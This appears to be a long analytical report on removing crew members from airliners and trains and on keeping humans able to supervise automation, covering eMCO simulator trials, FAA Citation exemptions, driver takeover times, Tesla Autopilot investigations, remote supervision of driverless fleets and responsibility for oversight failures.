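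Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, describe the first trial, which used an Airbus A320 simulator. They planned for ten crews to fly twice, once with an interrupted rest and once with an uninterrupted one. They had trouble recruiting pilots, so five crews flew once each. The captain always flew, and the first officer slept in the cockpit. For three crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews finished a 150-minute rest and faced the same problems about 40 minutes afterwards.

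Both groups dealt with the engine fire equally fast. While alone, the captains rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But one of the three first officers whose rest was cut short felt unfit to act, and the captain had to complete the steps alone, with more effort. The first officers were also already awake and in their seats when the fire began, and a fire that woke the sleeping pilot would have been a harder test. Even if all three interrupted crews succeeded, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%.

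Four of the five crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was resting, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews had arrived at three in the morning and began the flight at six, so they would probably have been tired even with a second pilot beside them. The trial cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone, because no crew kept both pilots at the controls throughout. The early start was realistic, though, since long-haul pilots often fly through the night.

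The second trial ran for nine test days in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. This time the captain left and the junior pilot flew alone. The captain waited awake in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, returned about two minutes after the call, and then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes to simulate grogginess. The trial therefore tested working alone and coming back together as a crew, but not the effects of sleep.

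One pilot, alone and dealing with the sick passenger, chose the wrong diversion airport. After the captain returned, the crew worked through the options together and corrected the mistake. Pilots who called the captain early had a lower workload than those who waited. Workload could become high in the hydraulic failure, though it varied a lot between crews. A captain who returns to find two hydraulic systems lost is unlikely to stay quiet for 15 minutes, and most participants found the 15-minute rule hard to follow. Several called it artificial.

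The choice of the wrong airport is a good example of what a cross-check catches, but it is weak evidence of how often lone pilots make such mistakes. Two-pilot crews choose badly too, and none flew these scenarios for comparison. If 5% of two-pilot crews and 10% of lone pilots would choose the wrong airport, researchers would need about 430 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Niedermeier and Buch acknowledged that their sample was too small for any statistical conclusion and set out only to identify possible problems.

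### Sleep, oxygen and toilet breaks

According to earlier research, sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner covers about 500 km in that time. People also judge their own grogginess poorly, so a pilot who feels ready may not be. If the lone pilot collapses, the aircraft may have to fly itself for half an hour or be flown by someone who is still groggy.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves much less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time, and Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this is possible. They assumed that an aircraft suitable for eMCO would descend automatically, which would protect both pilots if it worked. Without an automatic descent, the loss of pressure could disable both the lone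 pilot and the backup.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. The lone pilot cannot leave the seat, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the longest rest period. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand over to a colleague who had just woken up. Shorter rest periods would help, but they would also give the other pilot less sleep.

### What "not demonstrated" means

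Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". The main gaps were cross-checking, sleep inertia and the detection of incapacitation. This is a weaker claim than that eMCO is unsafe, which would require evidence that eMCO crews have more accidents, or make more serious errors, than crews with two pilots at the controls.

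Some of the uncertainty comes from the manufacturers. They told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but not what the system would consist of or how well it could detect incapacitation. They also gave no details of the systems that would support briefings when a pilot leaves or returns. The researchers therefore had to judge the idea without knowing how its main safeguards would perform. A finished aircraft might perform better than they could assume, or the safeguards might have flaws that nobody outside the companies has had a chance to find.

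A regulator should still refuse permission on this evidence. The manufacturers want to change a system with a very good safety record, they have the missing information, and passengers would bear most of the risk if the manufacturers were wrong.

The result also depends on what eMCO is compared with. The researchers compared it with two pilots who fly together, apart from an occasional nap. Many long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. Switching these flights to a two-pilot eMCO crew would lose more than the comparison suggests.

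### The case for and against

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. Airbus has said that its design should also reduce workload, give more help with system failures and allow a safe toilet break.

The best argument for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) is that airlines already leave one pilot to fly alone. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. According to the survey, pilots also fall asleep without planning to. With eMCO, each pilot could sleep longer during cruise, when there is usually time to deal with a problem, and both could be fresher for the landing. In the A320 trial, only two pilots had uninterrupted rest. They slept for an average of 99 minutes, with mixed effects on their fatigue afterwards.

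Manufacturers and airlines also have a financial interest in eMCO, which is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. An aircraft that needs fewer pilots would be easier to sell. Yet Rutten and colleagues did not expect savings under the present limits on pilots' working hours. Savings might be possible if regulators allowed longer shifts on eMCO flights, but the researchers found no sign of such a plan. Longer shifts would also use up some of the extra rest that makes eMCO attractive.

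Pilots' unions suspect this is the real aim. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents them, argues that the industry wants fewer pilots and longer duty hours at no cost to itself. It also says putting economic gains first tends to harm safety.

The unions can point out that accident records understate what a second pilot does, because when one pilot catches the other's mistake, there is no accident to record. They can also cite the Überlingen collision, where a controller working alone noticed the danger too late. And they have reason to doubt that eMCO would be the last step, since an Airbus executive has already called single-pilot flying the next logical one.

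Unions have an interest too, because fewer pilots per flight means fewer jobs for their members. They were also wrong to predict that airliners would become less safe without flight engineers, although that change still left two pilots in the cockpit.

The two sides disagree mostly about how much of today's safety comes from having a second alert pilot during cruise. Airlines could measure this by having observers on ordinary flights count the mistakes that one pilot makes in cruise and the other catches, and note how long each would have taken to become dangerous. If such catches are rare or trivial, the manufacturers' case becomes much stronger.

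The dispute also affected how EASA presented the research. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, IATA and pilots' associations among the groups that advised the project. EASA kept the researchers away from public events because the subject was so sensitive. After the results came out, the flying magazine FLYER reported the unions' view that the idea of single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now.

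### Flying a whole airliner alone

Single-pilot operations would remove the second pilot from take-off and landing as well. Regulators already allow this in some small jets, such as the HondaJet, if the autopilot and certain other equipment are working. Rutten and colleagues reject simply extending those rules to airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety in small aircraft.

Rutten and colleagues also list problems with detection, boredom, cross-checking and ground support that the industry would have to solve first. Many of these also apply to eMCO, but with eMCO a second trained pilot is at least on board.

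### Why the United States withdrew permission for older Citations

Older Cessna Citation business jets normally require two pilots. From 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. It ended this practice in September 2026.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) largely concerns violations of the exemptions' conditions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices the exemptions did not allow, and improper tests of pilots, some with falsified records. The FAA withdrew or refused to extend 13 of the 14 exemptions held by one group of training providers. Oversight was also difficult because the providers held the exemptions but had no further contact with the pilots who used them. A pilot could continue to fly alone without knowing the exemption had ended.

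The FAA also cited 18 years of accident data, in which older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Cessna jets certified for one pilot. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison does not show how much a second pilot would have helped. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the accident record as more than twice that of two-pilot flights. That comparison would be stronger evidence for a second pilot, but it is not in the FAA's notice.

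The rate is also per aircraft, not per hour. The two groups would be equally safe per hour if the older jets each flew twice as many hours, but the older jets would have four times the hourly accident rate if they flew half as many.

*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) describes two recent crashes that the FAA cited. In May 2025, a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board. Its pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. That December, another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven. A second pilot was on board but was not qualified to act as co-pilot. When the FAA issued its notice, investigators had not determined the cause of either crash.

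Business aviation groups objected that the decision punished pilots who had followed the rules along with those who had not. They also complained that the FAA had not warned the people affected, and an owners' group asked for the data behind the decision. In October, Bedford conceded that the FAA might have worked better with the industry. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports him saying that extra training and aircraft changes could be worth considering.

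One option is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modified aircraft design. This would tie permission to fly with one pilot to equipment that an inspector can see in the cockpit, so pilots would no longer depend on a training provider's exemption. It would not prevent poor training or falsified tests, which were the FAA's main complaint.

### Two people in the cockpit

After the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended keeping a second person in the cockpit, who does not have to be a pilot. When one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant can step in. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft but can open the door, which might have been enough to let the Germanwings captain back in.

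The recommendation that a flight attendant stay in the cockpit when one pilot leaves is a modest safeguard. A determined pilot could overpower the attendant or crash the aircraft before anyone understood what was happening, and in some earlier cases even a second pilot in the cockpit could not prevent a crash. The practice also gives more people access to the controls. Deliberate crashes are so rare that no airline could tell from its own record whether the recommendation had prevented one.

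Under eMCO, a pilot would be alone for much longer. The Germanwings captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes on the outbound flight, while an eMCO rest can last 150 minutes. Where the other pilot sleeps would therefore matter, because a pilot asleep in the cockpit can wake up and reach the controls, but one asleep in a cabin bunk could be locked out. An airline could ask a flight attendant to sit in the cockpit for the whole rest, but it would then need someone else to look after the passengers.

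### One-person train crews

A train is better suited to a single operator than an airliner is, because it can usually stop safely and automatic controls can enforce signals and speed limits. The conductor on an American freight train is mostly needed when something goes wrong. While the engineer stays with the locomotive, the conductor can walk back to inspect the train, deal with a blocked road crossing or guide the emergency services.

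There is little evidence on whether one-person crews are less safe. FRA changed its position between 2019 and 2024, but the two positions conflict less than they appear to, because without more data no one can prove that one person is enough or measure how much a second one helps.

A railway could run one-person trains for ten years without a serious accident and still have very little evidence that they are as safe as two-person trains. Suppose its one-person trains run two million miles a year, and that two-person trains have one serious accident every 20 million miles. If one-person trains were just as safe, the railway should expect one serious accident in ten years. If they were twice as dangerous, it should expect two, but it would still have about a one in seven chance of having none.

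Railways that use one-person crews may also differ from other railways. Indiana Rail Road's good record is evidence that one person can be enough with its daytime shifts and low speeds, but it isn't evidence that a railway with long night shifts could safely adopt the same crew size without those conditions. At Lac-Mégantic, a second crew member might have questioned how the engineer had secured the train, or might have made the same mistake.

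FRA's default of two people with exceptions is a reasonable response to this uncertainty. A railway that wants to use one person must explain how it will manage. The exceptions could also produce better evidence if railways had to report near misses and the hours and distances their one-person trains run.

### A checklist for removing a crew member

A regulator, company or union can use these questions to judge a proposal to remove a crew member.

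1. What does the person do now? Watch real crews at work, because a job description may leave out informal checks and help with unusual problems.
2. Who or what will do each task instead? If the answer is that the remaining operator will be more careful, nobody has replaced the cross-check.
3. Can the replacement act in time? Count the time needed to notice the problem, wake or contact someone, explain the situation and take control, and compare it with the time available at the worst point in the journey.
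4. Could one event disable both the operator and the replacement? Check for loss of cabin pressure, a power failure, a lost data link and a storm that affects every vehicle one remote supervisor is watching.
5. What is the comparison? It should be the crew that works the same route at the same hours today, including any extra people who let others rest.
6. Have independent experts tested the actual equipment? If the manufacturer will not share the details, treat the safeguard as unproven.
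7. Could the trials have revealed a problem? Look for enough crews, a comparison group and emergencies that begin while the resting person is still asleep. The researchers should also have decided in advance what would count as a failure.
8. Where do the savings come from? If they depend on longer shifts or weaker training rules, assess those changes as part of the same proposal.
9. Who will check that the conditions still hold in five years? Someone needs the authority to inspect training, records and equipment, and to reach every operator if permission ends.
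10. Can the company reverse the change? It could begin with a few routes and short periods alone, and agree beforehand which results would bring the second person back. That will be much harder once it has bought vehicles with only one seat at the controls.

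## Keeping a human able to supervise automation

Airliners, partly automated cars and some driverless taxis rely on a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. The more reliable the automation is, the fewer failures that person sees and the less practice they get at stepping in, so they can be a poor backup when it does fail.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of this problem. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers often automate a process because they consider people inefficient and unreliable. But they cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the jobs that nobody knew how to program and must take over when the machine fails. A takeover usually happens because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having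 had less practice.

Checking the machine is also difficult. A company installs a computer to make certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person can, then asks a person to check them. The person cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argues that the person has "an impossible task" if the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

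The argument that people cannot supervise automation if they cannot check its calculations is too strong for some vehicles. A driver cannot check how a car calculated its path, but can see that it is heading for a parked lorry. The argument works better when the error is hard to see, such as when an aircraft follows a false satellite signal. It also rests largely on reasoning and experience from industry, so it needs evidence from transport.

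### How supervision weakens

Attention is the first thing to fade when a person supervises automation. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. People in such experiments miss more signals as time passes but still catch some, so half an hour is better seen as a warning than as a limit. Giving operators a task does not necessarily keep them attentive. Bainbridge notes that plant operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

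Drivers trust automation more with every uneventful journey, but one driver's experience is very weak evidence of how often the system fails. Suppose a partly automated car needs its driver to prevent a crash once in 1,000 trips. A commuter who makes 450 trips a year has nearly a two in three chance of going the whole year without having to intervene, and may reasonably conclude that the car can manage alone. Yet 100,000 such commuters would need to prevent 45,000 crashes a year.

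Someone who has not been controlling a vehicle also loses track of what is happening around it. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. A driver who looks up from a film has only a few seconds to see which lanes are free and how fast the traffic behind is approaching.

Operators gradually lose manual skill when they rarely use it. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while an unpractised one overcorrects, waits to see the effect and corrects again. During a fault, an unpractised operator may be unable to tell whether the machine or their own clumsy control is causing the trouble. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A good safety record with experienced pilots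 or drivers may therefore not last once they retire.

Inattention and loss of skill need different remedies. Simulator training maintains skill, but it will not keep a driver alert on a quiet motorway. A camera that checks the driver's eyes can help with attention.

### What happens in a takeover

With conditional automation, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget runs from that request until the system can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time is how long the driver needs to start controlling the car deliberately. Researchers often treat deliberate control as starting when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel.

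*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the largest recent review of the subject, covers 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. One of these analysed 520 takeover cases and found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' data probably came from test drivers who were already watching the road, so ordinary owners may be slower.

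Takeover time depends on the situation as well as the driver. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower in one study but not in another. People also respond more slowly when they have more time. One study found an average of 2.1 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to take over and 3.5 seconds when they had 11.

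Average response times don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. In a hypothetical example, a car that does not brake by itself is travelling at 120 km/h towards an obstacle, and the driver has seven seconds to respond. If half of drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and the average is 2.8, about one in 50 would not have touched the controls when the seven seconds ran out. The calculation assumes a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, similar to the spread in many experiments.

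Far more drivers would respond too late with seven seconds' warning than with ten. The car covers 233 metres in seven seconds and needs 111 metres to stop with firm braking, so the driver has to start braking within 3.7 seconds. About 22% of drivers would brake too late, compared with about 2.5% given ten seconds' warning. Some late drivers could still avoid a crash by swerving or braking harder, but a driver who has just looked up may swerve into another car.

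Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over from the automation, though some researchers have doubted that this is enough. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare suggest allowing 5 to 15 seconds. On average, that leaves about six seconds after the driver's first deliberate input, more than twice the time taken to make that input. The driver can use those seconds to understand the situation and steer or brake smoothly.

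A quick first response is also a poor guide to how well someone then drives. The time drivers need to get their hands and feet back on the controls varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. Rezaei and Azarmi, who used cameras to estimate drivers' readiness, found that adjusting posture, scanning the road and taking hold of the wheel typically took more than 1.6 seconds. Researchers judge the driving that follows by measures such as steering, lane position and closeness to a collision, but have not agreed on a standard. A driver who brakes violently may score well for distance from the obstacle but endanger the car behind.

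Liang and colleagues propose that cars predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a safety margin. They also argue that this time budget can be too long, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm, but they have not yet measured how long is too long. A longer budget also requires the car to detect the problem earlier. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It can predict the end of a motorway from that distance, but it may not detect a tyre in the road until much later. It then has to brake or steer by itself. It also needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre for when the driver never responds.

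### Whether drivers need something to do

If watching a machine dulls attention, a small task might keep drivers more alert. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues tested 38 drivers in a simulator for *When Context Dominates* (2026). Each driver went through six takeovers, three with a pedestrian walking into the road and three with a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking a lane. Before each takeover, the driver either had no extra task, held a conversation, or did a memory exercise that compared each item they heard with the one two steps earlier.

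The time drivers took to deal with a hazard depended much more on the type of hazard than on the extra task. After their first input, they took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to deal with the vehicle. The extra tasks had no clear effect on these times. But drivers rated the memory exercise about a third less mentally demanding than having no task, and their skin showed fewer signs of arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive watching is itself a strain, and that a structured, undemanding task might keep drivers more consistently ready.

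That conclusion goes well beyond the driving results. Because the researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first input, the times do not show who responded fastest to the request. The memory exercise changed the length of the manoeuvre by only 0.05 seconds on average, but the margin of error was about 2.4 seconds, so the study could have missed an important effect. Drivers may also have neglected the tasks to watch the road, as the researchers acknowledge.

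The participants were 28 years old on average, and the researchers recruited many of them through a university. The pedestrian scenarios came earlier than the others, so practice may explain part of the difference between the hazards. Both tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so the results do not support letting drivers read or use a phone. A better test would compare the slowest 5% of responses with and without a spoken task, after an hour of uneventful driving.

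### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

With partial automation, the driver must watch the road the whole time, and the car may give no warning before it makes a mistake. Much of the crash evidence comes from an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated.

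In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard.

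NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that it encouraged confidence, while its checks on the driver's attention were too weak. The crash pattern supports this, but the counts cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than other systems, because a company that looks less hard for crashes will appear safer. NTSB found that Tesla had submitted about 85% of the reports that US carmakers must file on crashes with partial automation. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data that reveal most of these crashes, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

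In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*, the changes included more prominent warnings, extra checks away from motorways and eventual suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not accept NHTSA's analysis.

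NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the recalled Teslas had received the software update by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers watched the road. NHTSA had opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in updated cars. When the regulator covered the camera inside the car, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Auto Dealer Today reports that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it.

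Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even after a successful update. To tell whether it worked, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. The camera test is more direct evidence of a weakness, though only for drivers who cover the camera.

Later investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires the driver's full attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two NHTSA investigations, one opened in October 2025 into traffic violations and crashes, and one expanded in March 2026 over the system's performance in poor visibility. It also reports that NBC News found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. If even a few are genuine,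 the checks can miss a sleeping driver, though the videos don't show how often this happens.

In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told police that a driver assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further reports to NHTSA. Some details are withheld from the public versions of these reports, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the drivers were attentive or whether the automation contributed.

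### Satisfying the monitor without watching the road

Drivers can satisfy a monitoring system without paying attention. Older systems measured force on the steering wheel, which a driver could imitate by hanging a weight on it. Cameras are harder to fool, but the two fatal Ford crashes in 2024 show how an inattentive driver can still satisfy them.

In San Antonio, the car was travelling at about 75 mph towards a stationary vehicle. In the last five seconds, it covered about 167 metres while its driver looked at the central screen, apart from three glances at the road lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the timer for the next warning, so the system treated the driver as attentive. The driver had received two warnings in the previous half-minute and had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

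The San Antonio driver may have learned that a quick glance was enough to prevent a warning, or may have been glancing up out of habit. Quick glances are less effective in Euro NCAP's test, which requires a warning when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30 and resets the count only after a two-second look at the road. The driver would have exceeded that limit. Another warning might not have helped, since the driver had already gone back to the screen after two warnings, and this is a reason for the car to slow down if warnings do not work.

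In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same position and look at the phone. The camera system classified that person as looking through the windscreen because it could not detect the phone. The driver in the crash was also impaired and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the phone was only one of several likely causes.

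Ford replied that the NTSB had found no defect in how its system functions, according to CarPro's *NTSB cites driver inattention in BlueCruise fatal crashes*. This does not answer the NTSB's main criticism, which is that the system was designed to reset its timer as it did in San Antonio.

Both drivers also broke the rules for using the system. A carmaker cannot prevent every kind of misuse, but it can easily foresee that drivers will look at a screen during a boring drive. Several studies of everyday driving, cited by the NTSB, have found that people use devices more and look away for longer with partial automation than when they drive manually.

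### Whether supervised automation still prevents crashes

Supporters of partial automation can reply that crash reports include only its failures. When a car steers itself back into its lane while the driver is looking at a phone, there is no crash to report. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, where nothing corrects the steering. Partial automation could therefore make drivers less attentive and still reduce crashes.

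The best available comparison does not support this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared BMW and Nissan cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The NTSB reports that partial automation brought no further reduction in crashes. But the cars were 2013 to 2019 models, and newer systems may be better. A benefit could also be hard to see if drivers rarely used the system. If they used it for 10% of their miles and it halved crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by only 5%.

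Comparing crashes per mile with partial automation on and off can be very misleading. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and partial automation makes no difference to either rate. Drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways, but only 40% of their manual miles. Assisted driving will have 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving 2.8, so the system will look more than twice as safe.

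A randomised trial would avoid this problem. A carmaker could sell cars with identical crash-avoidance features and choose at random which owners get partial automation in the first year. Researchers would count every crash in both groups, including those that happened while the system was off. If 2.5% of cars crash each year, the carmaker would need about 60,000 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. That is a large trial, but it would involve far fewer cars than the two million updated in Tesla's recall. The trial could also compare different attention checks to show whether stricter ones prevent crashes.

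### Supervising driverless vehicles from a distance

A driverless car with no steering wheel cannot hand control to a passenger, so if it cannot decide what to do, a remote supervisor or someone who travels to the car has to help. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

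The simplest way a remote supervisor can help is to answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. A supervisor might also suggest a route around an obstacle, or steer the car directly over a data link. Direct control is riskier because the picture and the commands take time to travel. At 50 km/h, a car moves seven metres during a half-second delay. A supervisor can therefore help a stationary car with a difficult decision, but cannot be relied on to prevent a collision a second away.

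How many cars one person can supervise depends on how often they need help and how long each request takes:

maximum cars per supervisor = 1 + (driving time between requests ÷ time to answer one)

A hypothetical company runs a fleet of 600 cars. Each car needs help once every two hours of driving, and each answer takes one minute. One supervisor could in theory cover 121 cars, but would never have a break, and cars would often have to wait. The company instead employs one supervisor for every 40 cars, or 15 in total. Each supervisor gets about 20 requests an hour and is busy a third of the time, so the company might think it has plenty of spare capacity.

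Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights across the city, and each car needs help at a junction about once in every five minutes of driving. One supervisor can cover only six cars at that rate, so the 15 on duty can cover 90. Together they answer 15 requests a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 35. At any moment, about 525 cars are stationary, many of them at junctions that ambulances and fire engines may need to cross.

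The company would need at least 100 supervisors to avoid this, and it could not find another 85 within minutes. Reducing the number of requests would work better. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign without asking, avoid the affected area, or park away from junctions before they need help. A regulator could require a company to show what its fleet does when requests suddenly increase 20-fold or the data link fails completely.

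One supervisor's failure can also strand several cars. If the company assigns 40 cars to each person and one supervisor faints, about ten of those cars will ask for help in the next half hour and get no answer. A shared queue largely solves this, because the other 14 supervisors can take over the requests, but it does not protect against wrong answers. A supervisor who marks a flooded road as open could send many cars into the water if the software shares that answer with the fleet. The company could require a second person to confirm any instruction that affects more than one car.

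Overload also makes wrong answers more likely. With hundreds of cars waiting, a supervisor may start approving each car's suggestion without studying the picture. The company would still record a human decision for every request, but the supervisor would no longer be much of a safeguard.

### Testing whether supervision works

A supervisor needs enough time, information, authority, skill and attention, and a lack of any one of them can make the others useless.

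To test whether an operator has enough time to respond, a company should stage failures without warning and look at the slowest responses, not the average. The whole response, from the failure until the vehicle is safe, has to be fast enough for the worst point of the journey. Bainbridge argues that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the company should not build the system.

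How well the displays inform a supervisor is harder to measure. One method is to pause a simulator, blank the screens and ask the supervisor what the vehicle is doing, what it will do next and what is nearby. Wrong answers suggest that the displays leave out something important or bury it among less important information. The automation should also make its problems obvious. Bainbridge warns that it can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may compensate for ice building up on a wing until it no longer can, then hand the pilot an aircraft that is already hard to control.

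A supervisor who recognises a danger must also be able to act on it. Some controls become nearly unusable in an emergency, as the manual trim wheel did on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, so companies should test them under the conditions in which people will need them. Companies should also check whether supervisors can stop a vehicle, or a whole fleet, without asking a manager. They should find out what happened to supervisors who stopped one unnecessarily, because people who expect a reprimand will wait too long.

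To assess skill, the company can compare people who have spent months monitoring with people who have recently operated the vehicle by hand. Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should include diagnosing unfamiliar problems as well as rehearsing known ones. This practice is most expensive for the most reliable systems, where it seems least necessary, because their operators get almost none in ordinary work.

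Attention should be tested late in a shift, when it is likely to be worst. A company could occasionally show remote supervisors recorded hazards, count how many they miss, and tell them afterwards that it was a test. Bainbridge warns against making the automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. If supervisors miss many more hazards after half an hour, the company can rotate them sooner, give them more to do, or stop relying on them to notice hazards.

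## Deciding who is responsible when oversight fails

A company can test its supervisors carefully and still have a crash. Afterwards, investigators, prosecutors, employers and victims' families all ask who was responsible, and they often mean different things by "responsible".

### Four kinds of responsibility

People are causally responsible for a crash if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which usually requires that they could have known about the danger and acted differently. They are criminally responsible if they broke a law that carries a punishment, and prosecutors normally have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. They are civilly responsible if they have to pay for the harm. The usual standard of proof in civil cases is lower, and a court can divide the damages between several parties.

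An English case from the 1990s, *Mansfield v Weetabix*, shows that a person can be responsible under one of these headings but not another. A lorry driver crashed into a shop because a tumour he did not know about had lowered his blood sugar and impaired him. He caused the damage, but the Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent, so neither he nor his employer had to pay the shop's owners. If he had ignored several dizzy spells that week, he would have been responsible under all four headings.

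Causal responsibility also does not divide into shares that add up to 100%. At Waterfall, the train would probably not have overturned if the driver had stayed well, if the pedal had released despite the weight of his legs, or if the cab had contained a vigilance device. The driver's collapse, the pedal's failure to release and the lack of a vigilance device each caused the crash.

### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

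The person at the controls is the easiest cause to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this person often takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the operator takes the blame, the technology and the company behind it are protected in a similar way.

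One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators made the accident worse because they thought the valve was shut, and they received much of the early blame.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. A badly designed role also does not excuse everything the operator does. For example, an operator who falls asleep on a fourth consecutive night shift has a better excuse than one who watches a film on duty.

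In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. If a car learns to drive from millions of examples, its engineers may be unable to predict a particular mistake, and its driver may have no time to correct it. Someone could then die without anyone being fairly to blame. The two problems are connected because a company or court that cannot find anyone else to blame may blame the operator.

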